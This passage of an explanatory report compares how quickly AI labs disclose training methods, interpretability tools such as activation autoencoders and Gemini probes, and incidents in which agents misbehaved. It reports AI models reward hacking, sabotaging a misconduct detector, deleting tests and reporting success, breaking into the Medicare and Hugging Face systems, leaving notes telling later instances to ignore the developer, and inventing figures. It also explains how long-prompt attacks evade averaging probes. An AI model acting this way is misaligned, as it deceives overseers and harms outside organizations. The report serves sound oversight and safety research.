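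The model may also have learned to recognize the tests. Anthropic examined this before release with activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activations away from a chosen direction. The researchers found directions linked to a scenario being fake or a test, and suppressed them one at a time. On 100 synthetic honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 normally said it suspected a test more than 80% of the time and never misbehaved. With some of the directions suppressed, misconduct rose to as much as 8 or 9%, close to Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%. So on the data most like its training, much of Sonnet 4.5's advantage over Sonnet 4 may have depended on recognizing a test. Suppressing ten random directions produced no misconduct, which makes it less likely that the misconduct came from general damage to the model, though the researchers couldn't rule out that the test-related directions also carried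 some ethical content.

The results on the other tests were more encouraging. Sonnet 4.5 suspected a test on all 50 prompts about sabotaging research, but suppressing the directions raised its misconduct rate to only a few percent, compared with more than 40% for Sonnet 4. On the financial crime test, misconduct stayed at zero. Sonnet 4.5 also scored more than 50% better than Sonnet 4 on the automated alignment assessment, which covered about 400 kinds of situation. The later experiments suggest that training on test-like scenarios couldn't have produced much of that gain, so it probably came from other changes to Sonnet 4.5's training. Awareness of being tested may have inflated this score too, but Sonnet 4.5 still seems to be a real improvement on Sonnet 4.

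Readers in 2025 therefore had good reason to distrust the blackmail score, and many did, mainly because the model could spot a test. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reported that the model "appeared to learn how to recognize when it was being set up". Someone who knew about the training scenarios would have had a second, more practical reason. A more realistic test is the remedy for a model that spots tests, but not for one trained on something close to the test. Evaluating that model requires using a different test, such as the broad assessment, and giving the old score much less weight, however realistic the scenarios are.

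Anthropic was more cautious about Haiku 4.5 in that model's *System Card* (2025), where it declined to publish full results for the blackmail tests. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic explained that the model often remarked on being tested and that the tests were variations on only three scenarios, so it did not trust the results to represent behavior in real extreme situations. Yet its May 2026 announcement counted Haiku 4.5's perfect score as the first in an unbroken run. Only the scores from Opus 4.5 onwards are good evidence, because Anthropic had not trained those models on scenarios like the test.

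Models still recognized tests after this training stopped. In the later system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model talked about being tested significantly more than earlier models had, and that its internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic had so far seen only modest effects on behavior.

### Training on the constitution

The next method Anthropic adopted drew on Claude's constitution more directly. Models wrote large numbers of documents about the constitution, in the style of ordinary web text, and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The researchers trained a base model (one that has learned only to predict text) on this material, then taught it to chat using a small, general set of conversations. With a large collection of documents and stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although none of the material was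 about blackmail or the other tests.

These figures aren't directly comparable with the fall from 22% to 3%, because they measure blackmail alone instead of an average of three tests, and the starting model was different. A rate of 19% is also too high for a product. But the result shows that a model can apply a general description of good character to a situation the description never mentions, which is desirable in a method that has to work outside the tests.

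The model learned the content of the constitution better from documents than from chat. When the researchers converted the same documents into questions and answers about Claude's values, models trained on those were worse at recalling facts and at avoiding invented ones. The researchers suspect that a base model is used to absorbing facts from documents, whereas a chat about unfamiliar facts may teach it that the assistant makes things up.

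About 12,000 of the stories dealt with what the researchers called good mental health. They showed characters setting boundaries, handling self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations, and often included the characters' inner thoughts. Adding these stories to the documents cut misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers do not know whether the psychological content was responsible, since any stories about kind AIs might have done the same.

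They also checked that the model had done more than memorize the constitution. Models that recalled its content better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less often. The effect lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least in a small model that they put through part of Anthropic's usual training. But even Opus 4.5 had not fully taken on the character it described. It could give one answer when asked what Claude thinks and another when asked what it thinks itself.

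Anthropic wrote that it had applied these techniques to every model it released from Opus 4.5 onwards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 was out by November 24, 2025, about five and a half months before the detailed account. The card's introduction describes the training only in general terms, naming reinforcement learning from human feedback and from AI feedback, though a later section deals specifically with training procedures and evaluation awareness. Anthropic had also discussed the constitution before May 2026, and the shorter post refers to that discussion. The constitution describes what Anthropic wants its model to be like, and the research added how the company trains the model to be like that and how well the training works.

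The work on difficult advice probably took place earlier than the release of Opus 4.5 suggests. The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4 to write the data because, they said, it was the most capable model that behaved well by default on this task. That choice would make little sense once Sonnet 4.5 was available, so they had probably designed the process by September 2025, more than seven months before publication. Some of that time went into further work, such as the comparison with the Claude 4.6 models, which could only have come later.

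Outsiders can now try the method themselves. The researchers published the stages for generating the advice, the exact wording of the instructions they added and removed, the approximate amounts of text and the results of leaving stages out. They ran their experiments on Claude models, which outsiders can't retrain from scratch, and warned that results elsewhere might depend on undocumented details of Anthropic's setup. But a university group could use an open model to test the central claim, that advice to users teaches a model how to act.

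### Inoculation prompting

Anthropic's second line of work dealt with reward hacking during training. For example, a model rewarded for code that passes automatic checks may hard-code the expected answers instead of solving the problem. Anthropic can fix the checks, but it can't find every flaw in thousands of training tasks.

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that this kind of cheating could lead to much worse behavior. Its researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks used to train Claude Sonnet 3.7, some of which allowed cheating. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that the model learned to cheat, as expected, but also began to consider harmful goals and cooperate with imagined criminals. When asked about its goals, the model reasoned privately that it wanted to hack Anthropic's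 servers, then made up a harmless answer. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own study, it built a deliberately weak tool for detecting misconduct. Ordinary RLHF made it behave well in chat but not when programming.

One remedy was to add a line to the system prompt during training saying that cheating was acceptable in this case. The model still cheated just as much, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90%. Strict warnings against cheating produced the worst misconduct.

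The researchers' explanation is that a model learns more from training than the rewarded action itself. If the instructions forbid cheating and the model earns reward by cheating anyway, it also learns to be the kind of system that breaks rules. If the instructions allow cheating, the same action implies nothing about its character, much as lying in a game of bluffing is little evidence that someone is dishonest. Openly inviting the model to cheat makes it cheat more. A milder line, telling the model that its only task was to make the grading script pass, prevented the wider misconduct equally well.

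This technique is called inoculation prompting. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues had published a paper on it, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), along with code, about a month earlier, on October 16. They came from an Anthropic research fellowship and several outside groups, and they tested the technique on supervised learning, in which a model copies examples instead of learning from rewards. In each of four settings, the examples taught a useful skill and a bad habit together. One set was correct solutions to math problems in which the user's guess was always right, so the model might learn to agree with users whatever they said. Asking for the bad habit in the training prompts and leaving the request out afterwards largely kept the model from picking up the habit, while it still learned most of the skill.

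Wichers and colleagues explain this a little differently. They say that training changes a model only as much as is needed to make it produce the examples, so if the prompt already makes the model cheat, training builds less cheating into its general behavior. This predicts that the prompts that most strongly bring out a habit should also be the best at preventing the model from learning it, and the researchers found such a pattern, though it was noisy. Their result is stronger than Anthropic's November finding in one respect, since their models cheated less once the prompt no longer asked for cheating. Anthropic's remedy prevented cheating from spreading into other misconduct, and it did so in reinforcement learning, which Wichers and colleagues had not tried.

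The technique requires developers to know which unwanted behavior to expect. In some cases it made models more likely to follow harmful requests, and its effect sometimes weakened as training went on.

The disclosure lag is harder to estimate for inoculation prompting than for the blackmail scenarios. In November 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had already started using the technique to train Claude, as a backstop in case cheating went unnoticed. This suggests that the use was recent, but Anthropic gave no starting date. The age of the programming tasks doesn't help much, since researchers can reuse old tasks just as they reuse old models. Sonnet 3.7 came out roughly nine months before the November paper, and Anthropic knew by September 2025 that the model cheated often. On one set of tasks from its training data, Sonnet 3.7 cheated 54% of the time and Sonnet 4.5 only 2%. But Anthropic credited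 most of that improvement to sturdier tasks and better monitoring, so the drop doesn't establish that inoculation prompting was already in use.

The basic idea could have given Anthropic an advantage over others for at most a few weeks before publication, because Tan and colleagues, who named the technique, studied it independently at the same time.

| Method | First use on a released model | First mention | Full release |
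|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios like the blackmail test | September 2025 (Sonnet 4.5) | At release, in one sentence of the system card | More than 7 months later (May 8, 2026) |
| Difficult advice and constitution documents | By November 24, 2025 (Opus 4.5) | By May 8, 2026, at the latest | About 5½ months later (May 8, 2026) |
| Inoculation prompting | Unknown, but in training use by November 2025 | October 16, 2025, at the latest | October 2025 for supervised learning, November for reinforcement learning |

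The two measurable delays are much shorter than OpenAI's delay with rule-based rewards and longer than its delay with safe-completions. They are more informative than their length suggests, because the unpublished detail about Sonnet 4.5 concerned how to interpret one of its results. OpenAI's customers lacked the details of a method they knew about, and they could still judge the product by its results.

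## How long are interpretability tools used inside a lab before they are published?

Outsiders can sometimes notice the effects of a new training method by testing a product, but they can't notice an interpretability tool, because it changes nothing that customers see. A lab can therefore use such a tool indefinitely without anyone else knowing. Anthropic mentioned its natural language autoencoders in February 2026, under a different name, and published the method about three months later, on May 7. By then it had used them in the alignment assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview.

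### How a natural language autoencoder works

A model computes a new activation for every token it reads. Anthropic trains two modified copies of the model to put activations into words. The first, the activation verbalizer, receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the activation reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the original numbers from the description alone. If the rebuilt numbers are close to the originals, the description must have contained much of the information in the activation.

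The training reduces the reconstruction error:

Error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the rebuilt one, and ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between their numbers. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

Variance explained = 1 − (error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

A score of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than guessing the average, and 1 means it rebuilds the activation perfectly. At 0.7, the remaining error is 30% of the error from guessing the average.

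In each training step, the verbalizer writes descriptions of activations, and the reconstructor uses them to recreate the activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, with more reward for a smaller reconstruction error, while the reconstructor is trained on the same descriptions. This fails if both start as plain copies of the model. A model has never received its own activations as input, so the first descriptions are nonsense.

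Fraser-Taliente and colleagues solved this with a warm start. They had Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and list the four or five features a model would most need to predict the next words. They then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor to reconstruct the activations from the summaries. The warm start explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8.

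The reward does not require the descriptions to be true or readable, so the two copies could in theory develop a code that the reconstructor can decode but people can't. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled while the reconstructions improved. To look for a code in the finished versions, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

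The researchers also tested whether the model used what the descriptions mentioned. Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet about a man who grabs a carrot. The description mentioned a rabbit before the model began the second line. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, converted both versions of the description back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit", but the change worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd.

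### What the tool found in the audits

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. One such prompt was a distressed late-night message from someone drinking vodka. The descriptions mentioned Russian before the model reached the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. In five such conversations, the descriptions kept naming the language the model would later switch to and hardly ever named another.

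The researchers suspected that faulty training data had taught the model to look for a user's "real" native language. They later found the kind of examples they had predicted, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The tool was useful here because nobody would have thought to ask about the user's nationality.

In another test, Anthropic rigged a code tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 told the user the tool had returned 491. Older interpretability methods had picked up signs of deception, so the researchers checked whether the model meant to mislead. An attribution graph, which traces the internal features that lead to an output, showed the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and gave that answer more weight than the tool's. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned deception only when the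 model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to deceive.

The findings about early versions of Mythos Preview were more worrying. Anthropic reported that in one task, the model had to avoid using macros but used one anyway and added a variable declaring that it hadn't. The descriptions presented the variable as a trick to fool a grader, although the model wrote nothing about grading. In a second task, the model was told not to modify test files. It deleted one that its own changes had broken and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The descriptions included worry about being penalized for deleting the file.

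Anthropic checked the second case with a sparse autoencoder, an older tool that breaks activations into a fixed set of learned features. Anthropic found signs that the model recognized it was breaking a rule, but nothing about a grader. It still trusted the descriptions, because about 10% of the tokens had descriptions that mentioned grading, and it suspected that the sparse autoencoder was too small to have learned the concept. Anthropic did not test whether thoughts about a grader affected the model's behavior.

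The tool's most important use was to detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so. According to Anthropic's May 7 post, the descriptions showed such suspicion in 16% of runs of a test for destructive coding and on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. The figure was below 1% in conversations from users who had let Anthropic train on their data.

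Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the measure responded as expected to two kinds of changes. They rewrote test prompts to look more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical into a casual message from someone in a lab. They also pushed the model's activations toward or away from the idea of being tested. The measure generally changed in the expected direction, though some differences after rewriting were small enough to be noise.

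The percentages are less reliable than the direction of change. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the tool's description of any of them mentioned a test. If 1% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, this rule would flag about 40% of responses. The real error rate seems to be much lower, since the rule flagged only two of 50 internal coding sessions, and both were about designing tests. But the researchers call the rule arbitrary and advise using the figures only to compare one test with another.

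Anthropic also tested the tool on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which led to odd habits such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI auditor had to find the motive behind these habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with the new tool and less than 3% of the time with other interpretability tools. When it could search the text from the first stage of training, an ordinary search worked well and the new tool didn't help.

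### Invented details

The descriptions often contain false statements. In the carrot couplet example, one description quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which isn't in the prompt. Given a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a source that the text didn't mention. Researchers call this confabulation, and it didn't become noticeably rarer with more training.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for ways to tell true claims from false ones. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighboring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

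All of these checks concern claims about the text the model had read, which anyone can compare with the original. An auditor mostly wants to know what the model was reasoning about, and there is no original text to compare those claims with. The rules of thumb may also apply to such claims, but the paper doesn't test this.

### February, April and May

Anthropic first mentioned the tool in the Opus 4.6 system card, under the name "activation oracle". Karvonen and colleagues had earlier used that name for models trained to answer questions about activations. Anthropic explained that its version wrote 256 tokens of free text instead of answering set questions, and left the training method for "forthcoming work". The card described the language-switching case but not the faulty training data that explained it. Its introduction to the tool did not warn that the tool could invent details.

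On April 7, in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic renamed the tool "activation verbalizer" because its training was unsupervised (it needed no answers known in advance), while Karvonen's was supervised. Anthropic now warned that the tool might confabulate, but said it considered a concept "solid evidence" if the tool mentioned it consistently. It again postponed describing the training method.

| | February (Opus 4.6 card) | April 7 (Mythos Preview card) | May 7 (paper, post and code) |
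|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Activation oracle | Activation verbalizer | Natural language autoencoder |
| Training | A fine-tuned copy of the model | Unsupervised | Both copies, the reward, the warm start and the code |
| Reliability | No warning in the introduction to the tool | May invent details | Measurements of which claims tend to be false |
| What outsiders could do | Read the findings | Read the findings more cautiously | Train the tool on an open model |

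The last step, reinforcement learning, made the largest difference. For Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, it took a day and a half on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and raised the variance explained from 0.38 to 0.71. A well-equipped university group could afford that. From February to May, outsiders could not check for themselves how often the tool was wrong.

At least one February result looks different in light of the May paper. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic reported "very high rates of unverbalized evaluation awareness" on the blackmail test. In May, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that on this test the tool detected suspicion less often than the model openly expressed it, and concluded that the tool had probably missed some. Both measurements used 50 random tokens, but different graders may have read the descriptions. The researchers wrote in May that their grader was hard to design because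 it had to separate descriptions that named a test from those that only described the format of a task, and they checked it by hand on 186 descriptions. The tool may also have changed, since by May it was writing about 500 tokens per activation. Readers in February could not judge how much the reported rate depended on choices like these.

The full lag is longer than the three months between the card and the paper, because Anthropic had to build the tool before using it to audit Opus 4.6. It trained the tool on an early version of that model, and outside testers at Apollo Research received an early version on January 24. The published recipe depends on Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, so the recipe was probably no more than about six months old when it was published.

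Kit Fraser-Taliente invented the method while he was in Anthropic's fellowship program, and Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt had proposed a similar design in 2023. The paper doesn't date the invention, so the delay between the first working version and publication is unknown.

### Probes in Gemini

Google DeepMind used a simpler interpretability tool, the probe, to catch users who ask Gemini for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads the activations of a larger model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes training probes to tell attack requests from harmless ones. The main model has to compute its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, whereas having a second language model read every request can double it.

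The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each token's activation by a set of learned weights to get a score, then averages the scores. If the average is above a threshold, the system treats the request as an attack. This works for short prompts, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a request in a large amount of harmless code.

As an invented example, suppose each token of an attack scores 10 and each harmless token scores −1. A 200-token prompt containing 100 attack tokens averages 4.5, and the probe flags it. If the same 100 tokens are in a 900,000-token prompt, the average is almost exactly −1, and the probe doesn't flag it.

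One of the new designs, MultiMax, uses the highest score instead of the average. In one version, it caught every long attack in the test but also flagged 44% of harmless long prompts, since a single misleading token among hundreds of thousands can trigger it. The researchers got a better balance by averaging scores within a sliding window of ten tokens and using the highest window average. This dilutes a stray token's score with those of its neighbors, while a real request still scores high because it fills the window. The weights in this average come from attention, a mechanism that learns which tokens matter most.

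| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted error on all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.2% |
| Attention probe, weighted average of all tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.5% |
| Attention probe with MultiMax scoring | 0.0% | 44.0% | 21.9% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| Attention probe also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.4% |
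| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading each prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.0% |

The last column weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because nearly all real users are harmless. The window design, trained only on short prompts, worked slightly worse than training on long prompts, which cost 22 times as much.

Flash had the lowest error of the classifiers in the table, but it cost more than 10,000 times as much to run as a probe. The researchers therefore used the probe for clear cases and sent uncertain ones to Flash. With about 8% of requests going to Flash, the combination made fewer errors than either alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

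When Gemini 2.5 Pro disguised the attacks as stories, the ten-token design missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

Kramár and colleagues write that their findings informed the "recent successful deployment" of probes in the public versions of Gemini. The paper was published in January 2026, after that deployment, but its body doesn't say when the deployment happened, so the lag from first use to publication is unknown. According to the reference list, the researchers consulted Google's safety framework on October 22, 2025. They were probably writing by then, with at least some of the results in hand, and the findings would have been about three months old when the paper appeared. The probes could have gone into Gemini before or after October 22.

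The delay could have mattered to other developers. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic had publicly proposed catching misuse with probes that need little compute. A company that adopted the plain averaging design would have had a monitor that missed nearly every attack hidden in a very long prompt. Google knew about this weakness before it published, although others could have found it by testing their own probes on long prompts. The paper gives the full designs, with formulas, and describes experiments on open models and data, but Google's own traffic and the thresholds it uses in Gemini remain private.

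### Are system cards now the usual place of first mention?

These two cases are too few to give a typical range. The autoencoder was published at least three months after its first known use in an audit, and the probes' lag can't be measured without a deployment date. Both lags plausibly lasted months, but well under the 16 to 20 months that OpenAI took to explain rule-based rewards.

Several of the other tools in Anthropic's cards were already public when the cards came out. For the Opus 4.6 assessment, Anthropic also used attribution graphs, which it had described in 2025. For Mythos Preview, it used persona vectors, also published in 2025, which represent personality traits as directions in a model's activations. Outsiders could therefore look up how these methods worked when they read the results. By contrast, Anthropic began relying on the autoencoder before the research was finished.

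A system card has to explain how a lab tested its model, so unfinished tools will often appear there first. Anthropic first disclosed that it had trained Sonnet 4.5 on synthetic honeypots in one sentence of a system card, and OpenAI first described rule-based rewards in the report it released with GPT-4. But labs don't always do this. Inoculation prompting first appeared in a research paper, and Google also gave its detailed account of the Gemini probes in a paper.

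A first mention in a card is also easy to miss or misread. Anyone who looked up "activation oracle" after reading the February card would have found the paper by Karvonen and colleagues, which describes a different way to train the tool.

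## How quickly do labs disclose failures they find in their own models?

When an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools such as a web browser) breaks into someone else's computer, it leaves traces outside the lab, so outsiders can often date the failure better than they can date a training method or an interpretability tool. They can also separate the time the company took to notice from the time it then took to tell anyone. In the best-dated cases of 2025 and 2026, companies took between a week and about seven months to notice, and then between one day and almost four months to disclose. The one-day disclosure came after the victim had gone public.

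### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time (June 18 in the United States), an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on a question about spending on medicines. The agent read internal files, but the site holds only totals, and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that an Australian minister released to parliament on November 23.

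OpenAI's security team had recorded the Medicare incident by August 12, 54 days after it happened. The team found it while searching back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". According to Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026), OpenAI started this review because of the Hugging Face incident in July, so it might otherwise have taken much longer to find the Medicare incident.

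OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on September 10, at least 29 days after learning of the flaw. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI told reporters that it had spent the time "validating and investigating the facts". The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where the agency's staff found it almost 36 hours later. On September 15, they confirmed the flaw and took the site offline. For 88 days after the agent used the flaw, anyone else who found it could have used it too, and OpenAI had known about it for at least 34 of those days.

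OpenAI's use of the public inbox was consistent with its *Outbound Coordinated Disclosure Policy*, under which staff who find a flaw in someone else's software generally follow the owner's procedure for receiving reports. This makes more sense for a researcher who has spotted a bug than for a company whose own model has used the bug to break in, and OpenAI had reserved the right to choose another route.

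The email, which followed a month of checking the facts, was also wrong, or at least incomplete. In it, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials (passwords and digital keys). In an apology published on September 28, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that it should have handled its response better. Anews reported that OpenAI now listed credentials among the things the model had accessed. OpenAI also named three other Australian organizations whose systems its models had entered, including a state crime statistics bureau and a state health department.

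Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the incident public on September 24 and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government. But the government was partly responsible for the last 14 days of the delay. Albanese's office heard about the incident only on September 19. The day before, the head of cybersecurity at Services Australia had texted a member of the minister's staff that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing without the agency's consent. The announcement came 97 days after the break-in. OpenAI did not notice the break-in for up to 54 of those days, kept it to itself for at least 29, and shared it only with the government for the last 14.

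On October 6, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney about new measures to prevent a repeat (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*).

### The Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI reacted much faster to the intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents broke in between July 11 and 13, during tests of their hacking skills, and obtained some private data. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that someone had attacked it. On July 19, a security alert led OpenAI to investigate unusual activity on its own network. It connected the activity to the attack the next day and disclosed its involvement on July 21. On August 26, it published a technical report and a summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR and Redwood Research, another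 AI safety organization, published an independent investigation the same day.

On these dates, OpenAI needed nine days from the start of the intrusion to trace it, one day to disclose it, and 37 days from tracing it to explain it in detail. But OpenAI had seen signs of trouble earlier. In late May, one of its teams noticed that agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert about related activity, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. The leaders who dealt with an outage in early July didn't know about the messages, so they let the tests resume.

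If detection means the first time anyone at OpenAI saw the behavior, the delay before disclosure was about eight weeks instead of one day. Most of that delay came from a failure to pass information on within the company. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical commentary on the forum LessWrong, notes that OpenAI wrote in its summary that the early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report that they "could have". Either way, the slow internal reporting mattered more than the slow publication, because OpenAI might have prevented the July intrusion by acting on what its staff had seen in May and June.

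### Failures that outsiders reported first

In the spring, AI agents left about 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German website for software developers. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report on the posts on September 4. OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the posts and decided not to disclose them.

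OpenAI argued that the posts were not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. That reasoning makes sense for deciding what deserves a research paper, since a second example of a known problem adds little, but it serves the website's owner poorly, who has no other way of learning what happened. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI acknowledged other incidents only after third parties had reported them, including an intrusion into RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

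Other companies have also been slow to disclose failures. On July 30, nine days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) dates the earliest breach to April, at least three months before the disclosure. Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies during a security test in May, and Google confirmed this only in September, after a press report. Anthropic's earliest incident probably came before the Gemini case, although bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, describes the Gemini case as the first known one of its kind. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot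 AI also reported incidents months late.

### OpenAI's six reports

OpenAI made its clearest statement about its own delays on September 16, in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. It uses "misalignment" to mean behavior that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. The company published six reports of such behavior and admitted that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". It had often waited until it could "collate several instances into one report", or had included incidents in the system cards of new models, according to the post as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*.

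The reports also let readers separate the two delays for failures that nobody outside the company had noticed. In one incident, an unreleased model from the Astra family wrote instructions into its own working notes telling its next instance to ignore the developer. OpenAI found 27 notes with unrelated instructions like these. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* dates the incident to July 18 and its discovery to August 9. In another, a model that was asked for earnings figures used someone else's access key without permission, failed to get the figures and invented them. This happened on May 15, and OpenAI discovered it ten days later.

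The oldest case dates from October 2025, when a model uploaded a file to the internet so it could cite the file as a source. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* appears to list the same case as discovered on May 25, 2026, which would mean that OpenAI missed it for about seven months. OpenAI described the six reports as covering behavior "observed in the last six months". That was correct, counting from when the company noticed the behavior, but a reader could easily think it had all happened since March.

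| Case | Event | Company noticed | First disclosure | Event to detection | Detection to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | July 11–13, 2026 | July 20 (first signs in late May) | July 21 | 7 to 9 days | 1 day (about 8 weeks from the first signs) |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | By August 12 | To the agency September 10, to the public September 24 | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days to the agency, 43 to the public |
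| OpenAI, instructions in working notes | July 18, 2026 | August 9 | September 16 | 22 days | 38 days |
| OpenAI, invented earnings figures | May 15, 2026 | May 25 | September 16 | 10 days | 114 days |
| OpenAI, uploaded source file | October 2025 | Apparently May 25, 2026 | September 16 | About 7 months | 114 days |
| Anthropic, three organizations | From April 2026 | No firm date | July 30 | Unknown | At least 3 months in total |
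| Google, three companies | May 2026 | No firm date | September | Unknown | About 4 months in total |

OpenAI disclosed the notes incident 38 days after finding it and the uploaded file incident after 114 days. Neither had a known outside victim or outside publicity. OpenAI took one day to disclose the Hugging Face attack, which the victim had already announced, and one day to acknowledge the wiki posts after researchers had published them. The comparison is rough because the Hugging Face attack was by far the most serious case and would have needed a quick response anyway. But the Medicare incident was also serious, and OpenAI waited at least 29 days to tell the victim when there had been no public announcement.

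Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes a new system in which any employee can flag an incident and OpenAI's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases that need minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require OpenAI to notify third parties, have no fixed deadline.

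These targets would have made a large difference to the six reports. The August 9 discovery came out after about 27 business days, more than twice the longer target, and the May 25 discoveries after about 80. But according to CNA, OpenAI said the Hugging Face incident would have been on the track with no deadline. The Medicare incident presumably would have been too, since it also involved a third party. So the framework sets deadlines for the milder failures and leaves the most harmful ones to the company's judgement. It also does not cover the time before anyone notices a failure, which made up more than half of the delay in the Medicare case and about two-thirds in the case of the uploaded file.

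The framework is voluntary, and OpenAI warned that the six reports don't cover every known case or show how often misalignment occurs. It did report that its monitors found a model telling itself to hide mistakes or misconduct in 2.15% of the notes they checked from the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27% for the later GPT-6 Astra.

### Findings that came out in later documents

Labs disclose many failures in documents about something else. For *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the non-profit METR used an AI agent to search public documents for cases of agents misbehaving, and found 24 with enough detail to include. Of these, 21 came from Anthropic's recent system cards, including 13 from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, and the other three came from an OpenAI blog post. METR believes most of the 24 happened in real use. Companies also told METR about two incidents on condition of anonymity,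 so readers can't tell at which company these happened.

A count of public cases mostly reflects which labs publish them. Anthropic's models account for seven-eighths of the cases, probably because Anthropic describes individual incidents at length in its cards. A company that published no such descriptions would have no cases in the count, even if its models failed as often.

The public occasionally sees the result of a failure before learning that it was a failure. In July 2026, OpenAI described an internal model that had left its test environment and submitted code to a public contest in training small language models quickly. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, six later record-holding entries used the submitted code, including one written by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Outsiders were apparently building on the code before they knew that the model wasn't supposed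 to have submitted it.

Labs can also publish a system card after releasing the model. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available on March 25, 2025, in what it called an experimental release, and published its model card, Google's equivalent of a system card, on April 16. For those three weeks, people were using one of the strongest models then available without any published account of its safety tests. The tests were presumably complete, or nearly so, when the model came out, so this is one of the few delays that came almost entirely from the time taken to publish the document.

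### What the law requires

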